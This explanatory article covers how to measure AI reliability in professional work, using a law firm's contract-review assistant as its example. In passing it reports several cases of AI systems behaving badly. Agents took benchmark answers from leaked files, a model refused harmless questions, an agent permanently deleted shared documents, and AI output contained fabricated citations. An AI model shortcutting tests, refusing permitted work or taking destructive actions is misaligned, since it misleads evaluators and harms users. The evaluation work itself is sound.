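# How to evaluate the reliability of AI models in professional work beyond public benchmarks

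## What it means to call a model reliable

A reliable AI model gives the same result when someone runs it again and keeps working when conditions change slightly. When it fails, its users can predict where, and the damage is small. People who use AI in paid work care about reliability because they have to decide how much of the output to check. A law firm that gives 400 contracts to an AI product saves little if a lawyer must still read all 400.

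Scores on public tests usually give only the share of tasks a model got right. Methods for measuring other aspects of reliability are new. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation "are only beginning to emerge".

Contract review shows most of the difficulties. When one company buys another, the buyer's lawyers search the target's contracts for change-of-control clauses. *The Massive Legal Embedding Benchmark (MLEB)* (2025), a set of search tests on legal text, defines the termination version as a clause that lets the other party end the contract if the company changes hands. If the lawyers overlook one, their client may pay for a business and then lose its largest customer. Suppose a firm uses an AI assistant to find these clauses.

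### Models, agents and products

Strictly speaking, a model consists of an architecture and its parameters, a very large set of numbers learned in training. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) settled on this definition in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* after screening 896 academic papers and reading more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They define a system as a model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. The EU's AI Act makes much the same distinction. According to the European Commission, a model needs additions such as a user interface before it counts as a system under the Act. A product is a system that somebody sells or supplies, including any instructions, document search and filters the seller has added to the model.

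Agents are harder to define. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from government evaluators in nine countries and the European Union, gives a usable definition, in which an agent pursues a goal autonomously, uses tools such as a web browser, and runs in a loop, deciding at each step what to do next. But usage varies a good deal. Lassiter and Bent's *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that OpenAI's definition stresses finishing tasks independently for the user, while Anthropic's stresses a model's control over its own process and tools. Two results reported for "agents" may therefore come from quite different kinds of systems.

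In the contract example, the bare model receives text and returns text. The product converts scanned pages, chooses which passages to send to the model, and displays the answer. An agent might also open the folder of contracts, decide which files to read, and follow a cross-reference from a schedule to the main agreement. A clause can go missing at any of these points. If the scanning software garbles a page, the model never receives the clause, and its 95% score on clean text does not predict what the lawyer will get. A product with a good checking step, however, may do better than its model does alone.

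A system can also fail when each of its parts works. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes a maintenance assistant whose search step retrieves a superseded procedure. The model presents the procedure as current, a technician accepts it, and the wrong repair follows, although no single component seems to have failed. The paper concludes that evidence holds only for the exact configuration tested, and that anyone who changes the model, prompt or a tool needs to retest whatever the change affects. NIST's testing programme also examines whole systems, which its glossary calls "applications" (NIST, 2025).

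Even a single setting can change how reliable a model is. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models simple questions in families of four close variants, and estimated how often each model would answer all four variants correctly on four tries each. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reached 80.5% when set to reason at length and 63.1% when set to reason briefly. A vendor that chooses the shorter setting to save money is therefore selling the same model with noticeably lower reliability.

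### Capability and reliability

Capability is what a system can do at its best or on average, and evaluators usually measure it as the share of tasks the system gets right. Suppose two versions of the contract assistant have the same capability: each finds 95 of the 100 change-of-control clauses in the 400 contracts.

The patterned version misses the same five clauses on every run. All five are of a type the firm already knows about: they treat a change of ownership as an "assignment" of the contract and never use the words "change of control". A lawyer can find them by searching the contracts for "assign" and reading the results. The erratic version also misses about five, but different ones each time, and nothing about a contract shows whether the model missed a clause in it, so the lawyer has to read every contract to be sure of catching them. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make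 the same comparison in general terms in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They argue that, at equal accuracy, targeted repairs and safe use with guardrails are possible when failures fall on a fixed and identifiable set of tasks, but not when they change from run to run.

That argument depends largely on the pattern being identifiable. If nobody had noticed that the patterned version overlooks assignment clauses, the firm would miss all five on every deal, even if it ran the assistant ten times. Repeated runs would help with the erratic version. If its misses were independent, two runs together would overlook only 5% of 5%, or one clause in 400, though someone would have to sift out the false alarms from both. Real models seem to fail in both ways. In *Humanity's First Exam*, averaged across models, roughly half of the shortfall in dependability came from questions that a model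 failed on all six tries, and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four properties, which they draw from practice in aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures kill people:

- Consistency: a second run on the same contracts finds the same clauses.
- Robustness: results hold up when the lawyer rewords the request or the files arrive in another format.
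- Predictability: the assistant's stated confidence separates its good answers from its bad ones.
- Safety, in a narrow sense: the failures that do occur have limited consequences.

Engineering has an older, shorter definition of reliability. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) takes it from an international standard, which defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Pan and colleagues stay close to this tradition, holding that a claim of reliability has meaning only alongside a definition of failure, a specification of the operating conditions, and documented evidence. Rabanser and colleagues reply, in effect, that nobody can yet define failure or specify the operating conditions for general-purpose agents. "Failure" is ambiguous because an agent may reach the right outcome by an unsafe route. The operating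 conditions are hard to specify because an agent may meet web pages and requests that no designer listed, and the software around it keeps changing. They therefore measure behaviour now and leave the formal definition for later.

The disagreement matters less to a professional buyer than to a researcher, because the buyer's job is narrower. A law firm can define an overlooked clause as a failure and decide whether a misquoted clause also counts. It can list the contracts it handles, such as English-language supply agreements, half of them scanned. The engineering definition becomes usable again within those limits.

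### A reliable test and a reliable model

"Reliable" has a second meaning, from psychology and education, where a test is reliable if repeating it gives the same score. Papers on AI evaluation use the word in this sense and also to describe a model that keeps doing the work properly.

A test can give a reliable score even when the model it measures is erratic. An assistant that misses about 5% of clauses, but different ones each time, will score around 95% on a 100-clause test, and its score will typically move by about two points from run to run if the misses are independent. On a 10,000-clause test, the typical movement shrinks to about a fifth of a point. The assistant is still as erratic as before, because the particular misses change even though the total barely changes. A stable score is therefore no evidence of a stable model, and an evaluator who wants to know whether the model is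 consistent has to compare its individual answers across runs.

Validity concerns what people can justifiably conclude from a score. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of AI models as judges, links reliability and validity to two kinds of measurement error. Random error makes results differ between repetitions, which reduces reliability, while systematic error pushes results the same way every time, which reduces validity. Suppose that every clause in the firm's test sits under the heading "Change of Control". The score would be consistent across repetitions, but it would mostly measure the ability to find a heading. Such a test lacks construct validity, meaning that it does not measure what it is said to measure. A test has weak external validity when its results do not carry over to real conditions.

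Poor repeatability also limits how much validity anyone can demonstrate. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), on the use of language models in psychology, explains that if scores from two sittings of a test correlate at only 0.40, the test's observed correlation with any outcome, even a perfectly measured one, cannot be expected to exceed √0.40, or about 0.63, because noise in the scores obscures any real relationship. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), on AI marking of students' answers, warns that a high evaluation score on one dataset establishes neither reliability nor validity, and calls for evidence from repeated runs, different models and cases of failure.

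### The parts of a test

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so people can compare models on the same tasks. For the contract assistant, it might be 200 agreements in which lawyers have already marked every relevant clause. *ContractEval* (2025) is a benchmark of this kind for commercial contracts. One of its measures is how often a model answers "no related clause" when there is one. Among models now more than a year old, the rate ranged from zero for the small Gemma 3 4B to over 30% for one version of Qwen3 8B, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1.1%. A model that returned some passage for every question would also score zero, so evaluators need to count false alarms too.

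Many professional tasks have no single right answer. To score a memo that advises the buyer what to do about the clauses, graders need a rubric, which is a list of criteria for judging the work. One criterion might be that the memo quotes each clause accurately, and another that it identifies whose consent the buyer must obtain. Some rubrics give more weight to the most important criteria.

Reading hundreds of memos takes skilled people a long time, so evaluators often give the rubric or answer key to an AI grader, a model that scores another model's work. The grader also makes mistakes, and the International Network advises evaluators to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro as their grader and had a second model, Claude Fable 5.2, examine the answers it rejected. Claude flagged about 3% of these as possibly right,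 but this check could not detect wrong answers that the grader had accepted.

A human baseline is the result that qualified people get on the same tasks under stated conditions. Without one, it is hard to know whether a model that finds 95% of the clauses in a contract is doing well, since a tired junior lawyer might find 85% or 99%. The baseline depends on both the conditions and the selection of tasks. For *Humanity's First Exam*, four people attempted each candidate question with pen and paper and no calculator, and their accuracy was 80.3%. The researchers then dropped every question that fewer than three of the four had solved, along with others that had flaws. Human accuracy on the remaining questions was 90.8%, partly because of this filtering.

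### What makes the work professional

In a professional domain, practitioners set the standard for work, and clients bear the consequences of its errors. It is up to competent lawyers to decide whether a contract review is good enough, because an outsider who finds it clear and confident may be unable to tell what it leaves out. The choice of grader therefore matters much more here than in a subject like arithmetic.

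The client often cannot check the work and bears the loss when it is wrong, though the law may later shift that loss to the firm. Pan and colleagues cite a report that Deloitte Australia prepared for the government, which contained nonexistent references and a fabricated court quotation, apparently generated by AI. They also cite Air Canada, whose chatbot gave a bereaved customer wrong information about discounted fares. Rabanser and colleagues add that the customer bought a full-price ticket because of the chatbot's answer and the airline refused a refund. A Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible, despite its argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity.

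How much reliability a job needs depends on whether a person reviews the system's output before it reaches the client. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish tools used with such review from systems that act unattended. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant if its work is reviewed, but unacceptable if it acts unattended. The review must also be thorough. A lawyer who only glances over the list of clauses that the erratic contract assistant found will not see the ones it missed.

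### Where models stand in late 2026

Capability has risen very fast. Agents now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day, and many older benchmarks are close to solved. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) reports that models exceed 90% on Massive Multitask Language Understanding, long a standard benchmark, and introduces a much harder exam.

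Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026 and found only small improvements in reliability over that time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, a test of easy questions, the top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when a question counted only if the model got every try on every variant right. The test is harsher than ordinary use because it includes only questions that at least one model had gotten wrong, and most of the wrong answers came from misreading images. On the text-only questions, which are more like reading a contract, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97% by the same strict measure.

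### Questions to put to any evidence

Suppose a vendor announces that its assistant finds 95% of change-of-control clauses. A buyer should ask which tasks the figure is based on, because clean, recent agreements in English are a different test from scans with handwritten amendments. The buyer should also ask whether the result came from one run or held over five, and whether the vendor tested the product on offer or only the model inside it.

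It also matters who judged the answers. Lawyers who had not seen the assistant's output might have marked the clauses in advance, or an AI grader might have compared the output with a key that nobody checked. Finally, it matters who reported the result. A vendor can run ten tests and publish the best one, and a satisfied user may never learn about the clause that both the user and the assistant missed.

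## Measuring consistency, robustness and the severity of errors

To find out whether a result holds over five runs, an evaluator has to run every task five times and measure how much the runs disagree. Rabanser and colleagues propose twelve measures of an agent's reliability. Four concern consistency, three concern robustness, two concern the severity of errors, and three compare the agent's stated confidence with its results.

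### Agreement between repeated runs

The simplest measure is outcome consistency. For each task, let p be the share of runs that succeed. The task scores (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent succeeds on every run or fails on every run, and 0 if it succeeds on half of them. The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is one half. Dividing the variance by that peak and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)².

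Two contract assistants can both get 50% of contracts right but have very different consistency scores. If one always succeeds on the same half and always fails on the rest, its consistency score is 1 on every contract and 1 overall. If the other has a 50% chance of getting any contract right on each attempt, its true consistency score is 0.

Five runs will not show that 0, however. Five results cannot split evenly, and the closest split, three against two, scores 0.04. One contract in 16 will give five identical results by luck and score 1. Averaged over all the possibilities, the erratic assistant scores 0.2. With K runs per task, the expected estimate is

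(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K.

The second term appears because the observed share of successes varies around p from one set of runs to another, and squaring turns that variation into an upward error. With p at one half and K at 5, the error is 0.2. Twenty runs would cut it to 0.05. An evaluator can also remove the error by multiplying the observed score by K, subtracting 1, and dividing by K − 1. Over five runs, this correction turns an observed 0.2 into 0 and leaves an observed 1 unchanged.

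Rabanser and colleagues chose not to make this correction. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the website they keep updated with their results, explains that their first formula mistakenly gave 0 to every task without a unanimous result. They designed the replacement to describe the runs they had observed, not to estimate the results of further runs. That is reasonable for comparing agents with the same number of runs. But a law firm cares about next month's contracts, so it should correct the figure. The tracker's scores for 15 agents range from 0.55 to 0.87. Correcting for five runs lowers those two scores to about 0.44 and 0.84.

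The outcome consistency score should be read alongside accuracy. One agent on the tracker has an accuracy of 16.7% and an outcome consistency of 0.80, because it fails most tasks every time. Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of accuracy, but outcome consistency is only partly independent. An agent that succeeds 16.7% of the time cannot score below 0.44, however its successes are spread across tasks, whereas an agent that succeeds 50% of the time can score 0. The lowest score on the tracker belongs to an agent with 50.3% accuracy.

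Two runs can also reach the same result by different routes. A contract agent might search all the files for the word "control" and open the matches on one run, then open every file in turn on the next. Rabanser and colleagues compare the mix of actions in each pair of runs and, separately, their order. To compare order, they count the edits needed to turn one sequence of actions into the other, divide by the length of the longer sequence, and subtract the result from 1, so two ten-step runs that are three edits apart score 0.7. A consistent route matters to an auditor who has to document how an agent reached its conclusion, but much less in creative work, where the researchers suggest leaving this measure out.

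The last consistency measure covers variation in cost, time and number of calls. The score falls as the standard deviation of these quantities grows relative to their average, and a score of 0.70 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 36% of the average. The paper gives the example of a data analysis agent that uses 1,000 tokens (the units of text for which model providers charge) on one run and 50,000 on an identical request, which makes it impossible to budget for even if its answers are accurate.

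### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Developers often report the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds, written pass@k. The chance that all k tries succeed, written pass^k, can be much lower. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on each try and the tries are independent, at least one of eight tries will almost certainly succeed, but the chance that all eight succeed is 0.9 to the power 8, or about 43%.

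The figure a buyer needs depends on what happens to the failed tries. A programmer benefits from eight tries if automated tests can pick out the one that works. But an airline whose agent answers the same question from eight customers needs all eight answers to be correct, because each customer sees only one.

The 43% assumes that the agent has a 90% chance of success on every task. An agent that always solves 90% of the tasks and always fails the rest would score 90% on both measures. The gap between the two scores therefore shows how much of an agent's failure is erratic, which a single accuracy figure cannot show.

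Evaluators usually estimate both figures from a handful of runs. Kelly and colleagues ran each question in their test of easy questions six times, then calculated how a model would score on four of the six answers drawn at random. Suppose a model got five of the six right. There are 15 ways to choose four answers from six, and only five of them leave out the wrong answer, so the model scores one third for getting all four right. Every choice includes at least one right answer, so it still scores 1 for succeeding at least once.

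### Robustness to changed conditions

Robustness is accuracy after a change divided by accuracy before it. If an assistant handles 80% of contracts correctly and 72% after the lawyers reword the request, its score is 0.90. Rabanser and colleagues cap the score at 1, so an assistant gets no extra credit if the change raises its accuracy.

The researchers tested changes to the request, to data formats and to how the tools worked. A competent clerk would hardly notice the first two kinds of change. For the request, OpenAI's GPT-4o model rewrote each task as a hurried user might write it, with typos and abbreviations. A carefully worded question about France's capital became "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower? (most recent census)". For the formats, the researchers renamed data fields and changed times such as 14:00:00 to 2:00 PM.

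To test for faults, they intercepted the agent's calls to its tools and gave each call a 20% chance of a timeout, a server error or a similar problem. However, in their published pseudocode, the software that creates the fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30% chance of recovery on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. All three retries fail about 10.5% of the time, so only about 2% of calls end in a lasting fault. An agent that makes ten calls has roughly a 19% chance of encountering at least one. A near-perfect score on this test is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than it would be if 20% of calls failed outright.

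A ratio of two totals can also hide changes in individual results. If, with the new wording, an assistant fails ten contracts that it used to get right and gets ten right that it used to fail, the ratio is exactly 1, although 20 results have changed. The lawyers therefore need to compare the results contract by contract. They also need to run the original wording several times, because an erratic assistant's results would vary even without rewording.

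### How bad the errors are

Two agents can fail equally often but do very different amounts of damage. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of two file management agents, both 80% accurate. One sometimes puts a file in the wrong folder, while the other has permanently deleted documents from a shared drive.

To measure the difference, the researchers write rules for the agent. Their airline agent, for example, must verify a customer's identity, refund the correct amount, and cancel only what the customer has asked it to cancel. GPT-4o then reads the record of each run and reports any violations. A low-severity violation counts 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a high one 1, and only the worst violation in each task counts.

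Risk is the chance of a violation multiplied by its average severity, and the safety score is 1 minus the risk. One agent on the tracker followed the rules in 94% of tasks, and its violations had an average severity of 0.53, so its risk was about 0.03 and its safety score about 0.97.

Rabanser and colleagues leave the safety score out of their overall reliability figure, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability. They argue that severe violations are rare by nature, and that an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe 1% of the time should not score well. A buyer should instead set a minimum level of safety and reject any agent below it.

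Their argument also applies to the safety score, which is still an average. An agent that commits minor violations in 4% of tasks has a risk of 0.01, and so does an agent that commits the gravest kind in 1%. Deleting a client's database therefore counts the same as four minor violations. Pan and colleagues also multiply chance by severity, but they add that the severity of agents' failures is often heavy-tailed, meaning that most do little harm and a few are catastrophic. In that case, an average over a few dozen violations is a poor guide to how bad a future one could be. A firm would do better to count severe violations separately and choose its own weights, since overlooking a change-of-control clause in the contract with the target's largest customer could easily cost more than overlooking it in a hundred contracts for office supplies.

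### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which must search the web, read files and combine what it finds. In τ-bench, the agent deals with a simulated airline customer and changes bookings in a database. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier review had found errors in the other 24.

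Each agent did every task five times under the same conditions. It also faced five paraphrases of each task, the altered formats and the injected faults. The tracker gives these ranges, with both benchmarks combined:

| Measure | How the researchers calculate it | Lowest and highest of 15 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | average of (2p − 1)² | 0.55–0.87 |
| Same mix of actions | similarity between pairs of runs | 0.77–0.90 |
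| Same order of actions | 1 minus the share of steps to edit | 0.58–0.78 |
| Steady use of resources | falls as spread grows relative to the average | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness to tool faults | accuracy with faults ÷ accuracy without | 0.81–1.00 |
| Robustness to new formats | accuracy after ÷ accuracy before | 0.82–1.00 |
| Robustness to rewording | accuracy after ÷ accuracy before | 0.76–0.96 |
| Safety | 1 − chance of violation × severity | 0.77–1.00 |

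Accuracy rose steadily from older models to newer ones, but reliability rose only slightly overall, with a moderate gain on τ-bench and a very small one on GAIA. Princeton reports that on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced. The small overall gain is partly due to how the researchers built the score. Most models already handled faults and new formats almost perfectly, so two of the three robustness measures had little room to rise. Overall reliability scores also fall in a narrow range. The agent with 16.7% accuracy scores 0.69 and the best agent scores 0.87, so a rise of a few hundredths is a larger share of that range than it looks.

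The consistency results are harder to dismiss. Agents often failed on a second run at tasks they had already solved. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and the researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways of solving a problem. On harder GAIA tasks, most agents' costs became less predictable. Some agents' outcomes became more consistent on these tasks, probably because they failed every time.

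Rewording caused more trouble than broken tools. On τ-bench, most of the leading models coped well with a hurried user's phrasing, but on GAIA several lost considerable accuracy. The researchers suggest that an airline agent has few valid actions to choose from, so a slight misreading often does no harm. On the open web, the same misreading can start a different search, and each later step builds on it. If they are right, changes in wording should do little harm when a model fills in a fixed form from a contract, but more when it does open-ended legal research.

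The newest models broke the airline's rules least often. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations, and severe violations were rare. The models' stated confidence also came closer to their average success rate, though on GAIA it became no better at predicting which tasks they would solve.

It is uncertain how far these results generalize. Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks, neither of which closely resembles legal or financial work. On each benchmark they tried only one scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it in a loop, and another scaffold might produce a different profile. They also turned off random variation in the models' word choice wherever they could, so agents with ordinary settings may be less consistent than the scores suggest. There were only 26 airline tasks, so a single task changes accuracy by almost four percentage points.

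The researchers also found that agents could get GAIA's correct answers from a file in their working folder and from copies of the benchmark online, and they closed both routes before producing the final results. An agent that looks up the answer will be very consistent, so such leaks can inflate reliability as well as accuracy.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Kelly and colleagues tested more recent models on single answers, without tools or a scaffold. On the strict measure in *Humanity's First Exam*, a model passes one of the 136 question families only if it gets all 16 answers right, so the five best models averaged 85.8% on this measure, compared with at least 96% on a single try.

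Small differences between models on a single try became large over repeated tries. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of single answers right and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 91.2%, a gap of 6.6 percentage points. On the strict measure, they scored 92.4% and 63.0%, a gap of 29.4 points.

Astra's figures also show why nobody can work out the strict score from the single-try score alone. If each of its answers had an independent 97.8% chance of being right, it would get 16 in a row about 70% of the time. It did far better because its errors fell on a few questions that it got wrong nearly every time. In four tries at each question, it was right at least once on 97.9% of questions and all four times on 97.5%. Astra is close to the patterned assistant, at least on this test. Opus 5.5 is more erratic, with corresponding figures of 94.2% and 87.8%.

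Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely lack the underlying ability, because the 12 best got at least one answer right in almost every family. That is a low bar, since a model needs only one correct answer out of 16, on any of four different questions. It can pass even if it fails one of the four every time.

Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any wrong answer had errors on only one of the four questions. The correlation between failures in the same family was only 0.09 to 0.20. A lawyer who gets a good answer to one wording of a request has therefore learned less than she might think about how the model will handle a very similar request.

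However, different models often failed on the same question. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. Using a second model to catch the first one's errors may therefore not work, because both may fail on the same question.

The strict score also depends on what counts as a failure, and Kelly and colleagues count refusals. Opus 5.5 declined to answer 1.6% of the time, although the questions were harmless, and this lowered its strict score by 4.4 points. In professional work a refusal is annoying, but a lawyer can see it and do the task herself. If she believes a wrong answer, she won't know that she needs to.

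### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

Rabanser and colleagues doubt that improving capability will, in practice, make it unnecessary to measure reliability separately. They accept that a model that is always right is also consistent and can state complete confidence without ever being wrong. But current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. As long as models make mistakes, those that fail in a regular pattern will differ from those that fail erratically.

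The objection gets stronger as accuracy rises, because a model that fails less often has less room to be inconsistent. At 95% accuracy, outcome consistency cannot fall below 0.81. *Humanity's First Exam* also gives the objection some support. Ranking the 18 models by single-try accuracy produces almost the same order as ranking them by the strict measure, with only two pairs of neighbours changing places. Someone who only wanted the most reliable model on that test could have picked it by single-try accuracy.

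The results are different for agents doing longer tasks. Two agents on the Princeton tracker have accuracies of 50.3% and 49.9%, yet their outcome consistency is 0.55 and 0.67. A buyer could not have told from accuracy alone which agent was less consistent. Even where the ranking stays the same, a firm needs to know the level of reliability to decide how much checking to do. For example, a model that leads with 92% on the strict measure still fails one family in 13.

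A second objection is that consistency is sometimes unwelcome, as in a brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can drop or reweight any measure that conflicts with their purpose. For most work in law, programming and data analysis, few people would want to drop outcome consistency.

### How many tests a claim needs

If the contract assistant makes no mistakes on 300 contracts, its true failure rate may still be above zero, because an assistant that fails on one contract in 500 would probably also get through 300 without an error. It is more useful to ask how high the failure rate could be before an error-free result on 300 contracts would be surprising.

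If the assistant has no failures in n independent trials, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. To derive this bound, suppose the assistant fails on a share q of contracts, independently. The chance of n clean results in a row is then (1 − q)^n. Setting this to 5% gives q ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses the same bound to show that establishing a failure rate of one in a billion by testing alone would take about three billion clean runs.

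For the law firm, a claim of "under 1%" takes 300 clean contracts, and "under 0.1%" takes about 3,000. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), which applies this rule of three to tests for harmful answers, gives the exact numbers as 299 and just over 2,995. It also shows that a model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts has a 73% chance of passing a 313-prompt test without giving any.

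Each failure during testing raises the number of trials needed. *CORE-RL* (2026), a study of control programs that learn by trial and error, calculates that showing a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two and 132 with three. If the firm finds one mistake in 300 contracts, the 95% upper bound on the assistant's error rate rises from 1% to about 1.6%. The firm cannot set that contract aside and start counting again, because a tester who restarts after every failure will eventually get 300 contracts in a row without a mistake from almost any decent assistant.

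The n in the formula must also include only cases where the error could occur. If the 300 contracts contain 75 change-of-control clauses, the assistant had only 75 chances to overlook one. Finding all 75 puts the rate of missed clauses below about 4%. Contracts without such a clause can reveal false alarms but not missed clauses.

#### Clustered cases

The rule assumes independent trials, and professional documents are rarely independent. Suppose the 300 contracts come from 30 templates, ten from each. If the assistant always gets either all ten contracts from a template right or all ten wrong, the firm has effectively run only 30 trials, and the bound is about 10%.

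Most cases will lie somewhere in between. Survey statisticians approximate the number of independent cases by dividing the total by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the size of each cluster and r is the correlation within it. If contracts on the same template were correlated at 0.20, the top of the range that Kelly and colleagues found for similar questions, the 300 contracts would be equivalent to about 107 independent ones and the bound would be 2.8%. The firm can't estimate r from a test with no failures, so it has to assume a value or borrow one from a test with failures. Collecting more templates is safer than collecting more contracts on the same template. Running 60 contracts five times each doesn't produce 300 independent contracts either, though it does show whether the assistant is consistent.

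*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) describes a system that turns written requirements into a formal engineering language and revises its output until a checking program finds no errors. It succeeded in all 604 cases, and the paper concludes that the failure rate is below about 0.5%. But each case pairs a prompt with one of four models. If every prompt went to all four, and the models tended to succeed or fail together, the evidence would be closer to 151 independent cases and the upper bound on the failure rate closer to 2%. "Failure" also means only that the output did not pass the checker, so a specification that misstates what the customer wanted can still count as a success.

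#### Model updates

The bound applies only to the version the firm tested. If the vendor replaces the model after 200 of the 300 contracts, the new version has only 100 clean results, which support a bound of "under 3%". Adding the earlier 200 would mean assuming that the update made nothing worse, which is usually what the firm is trying to find out.

This limits what a firm can learn from ordinary use. If it reviews 100 contracts a month and the vendor updates the product monthly, no version will have enough clean results to support a claim of an error rate below 3%. The firm can get around this by keeping a set of 300 varied contracts with checked answers and running each new version on all of them. It has to keep the set from the vendor, because if the vendor tunes the product on those contracts, a clean result will be weak evidence of how the product handles others.

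## What public benchmark scores show about professional work

A firm can hide its own test contracts from a vendor, but anyone can read the tasks in a public benchmark. Suppose the vendor of the contract assistant advertises that its model scored 88% on a public legal benchmark. Before concluding that the assistant will be reliable on its own contracts, the firm has to accept five premises:

- The benchmark's tasks represent the firm's work.
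- The model had not seen the tasks or their answers before the test.
- The answer key is right.
- The average score applies to the contracts the firm has in front of it.
- The benchmark tested the same system that the firm will use.

Each of the five premises needs its own evidence, and even if all five hold, the firm still has to test the model's consistency. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides the inference from benchmark score to safe deployment into similar steps and documents failures at each.

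### Whether the tasks represent the work

Most benchmarks contain little real work. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences up to 2024. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and more than a quarter used only constructed ones, such as questions about what the speakers in an invented conversation believe.

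The way researchers collect tasks can also skew a score. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score does not predict how well it handles larger numbers. A benchmark built only from contracts published by listed companies would have the same problem, because few of those contracts would resemble the two-page agreements that small suppliers sign.

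Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These figures depend partly on the reviewers' judgement. When two reviewers coded the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also stops before the recent wave of benchmarks written by practitioners.

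Those newer benchmarks are much closer to real work. For *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)* (2025), Fennelly, Vidgen and colleagues had 76 bankers, consultants, lawyers and doctors write 200 tasks that would take an expert 3.5 hours on average. *Xpertbench* (2026), from ByteDance, has 1,346 tasks in fields including finance, law and education. The best models scored 64.2% on APEX and 66% on Xpertbench.

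Both benchmarks award points for meeting the criteria in a rubric, so a typical answer is partly right, and neither figure means that a model would fail a third of a professional's ordinary tasks. ByteDance also asked its experts for tasks that leading models would probably get wrong, then kept those that gave models substantial trouble, so its scores probably understate how well models do routine work.

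### Two legal benchmarks

On October 1, 2026, Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* showed three models within 0.3 percentage points of each other: Claude Fable 5 at 88.56%, Claude Fable 5.1 at 88.51% and Gemini 4 Argon at 88.30%. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2026) reported a top score of only 0.37 on the hard questions of another legal benchmark. The age of the models explains little of this gap, since GPT-5 scored 86.02% on LegalBench and 0.36 on the hard part of PRBench.

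LegalBench mostly has short questions with one right answer, such as whether a contract clause has a certain effect, and its score is the share of right answers. On a yes-or-no question, a model that guesses is right half the time. PRBench instead requires the model to give open-ended advice. Its 1,100 questions, 500 of them legal, were written by 182 professionals based on their own work. The score of 0.37 comes from the 250 hardest legal questions, which lowers it further.

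PRBench's scoring is also harsher. According to Scale AI, which runs the PRBench leaderboard, each rubric has 10 to 30 criteria worth between −10 and +10 points, and harmful or incorrect advice loses points. If a question's positive criteria add up to 30 points, an answer that earns 16 but loses 5 for a piece of bad advice scores 11 out of 30, or 0.37. A lawyer who spotted the bad advice might still find the draft useful, but a client who followed it could lose money.

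An AI grader, OpenAI's o4-mini, decides which criteria an answer meets. It agreed with human experts 80.2% of the time, about as often as two experts agreed with each other (79.6%). The experts' disagreements leave some doubt about what a perfect answer would be.

For the firm, the LegalBench score of 88% and the PRBench score of 0.37 are relevant to different parts of the job. LegalBench is closer to recognising a change-of-control clause, while PRBench is closer to advising the buyer what to do about it. The difference between the scores therefore does not measure how far LegalBench overstates legal ability.

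Scores on PRBench have risen since the paper. Muse Spark 1.3 leads Scale AI's current list with 61.23 out of 100, an improvement of about 11 points over GPT-5 Pro's 49.89. The list apparently covers all 500 legal questions, so its scores are not comparable with the 0.37 that GPT-5 Pro scored on the hard questions.

### Whether the model has seen the questions

Once a benchmark is public, its questions can end up in models' training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models (models that have had only the first stage of training) on 20 benchmarks. The researchers showed each model a few examples from a benchmark and let it continue the text. Some models wrote out other questions from the same benchmark, with their options and answers.

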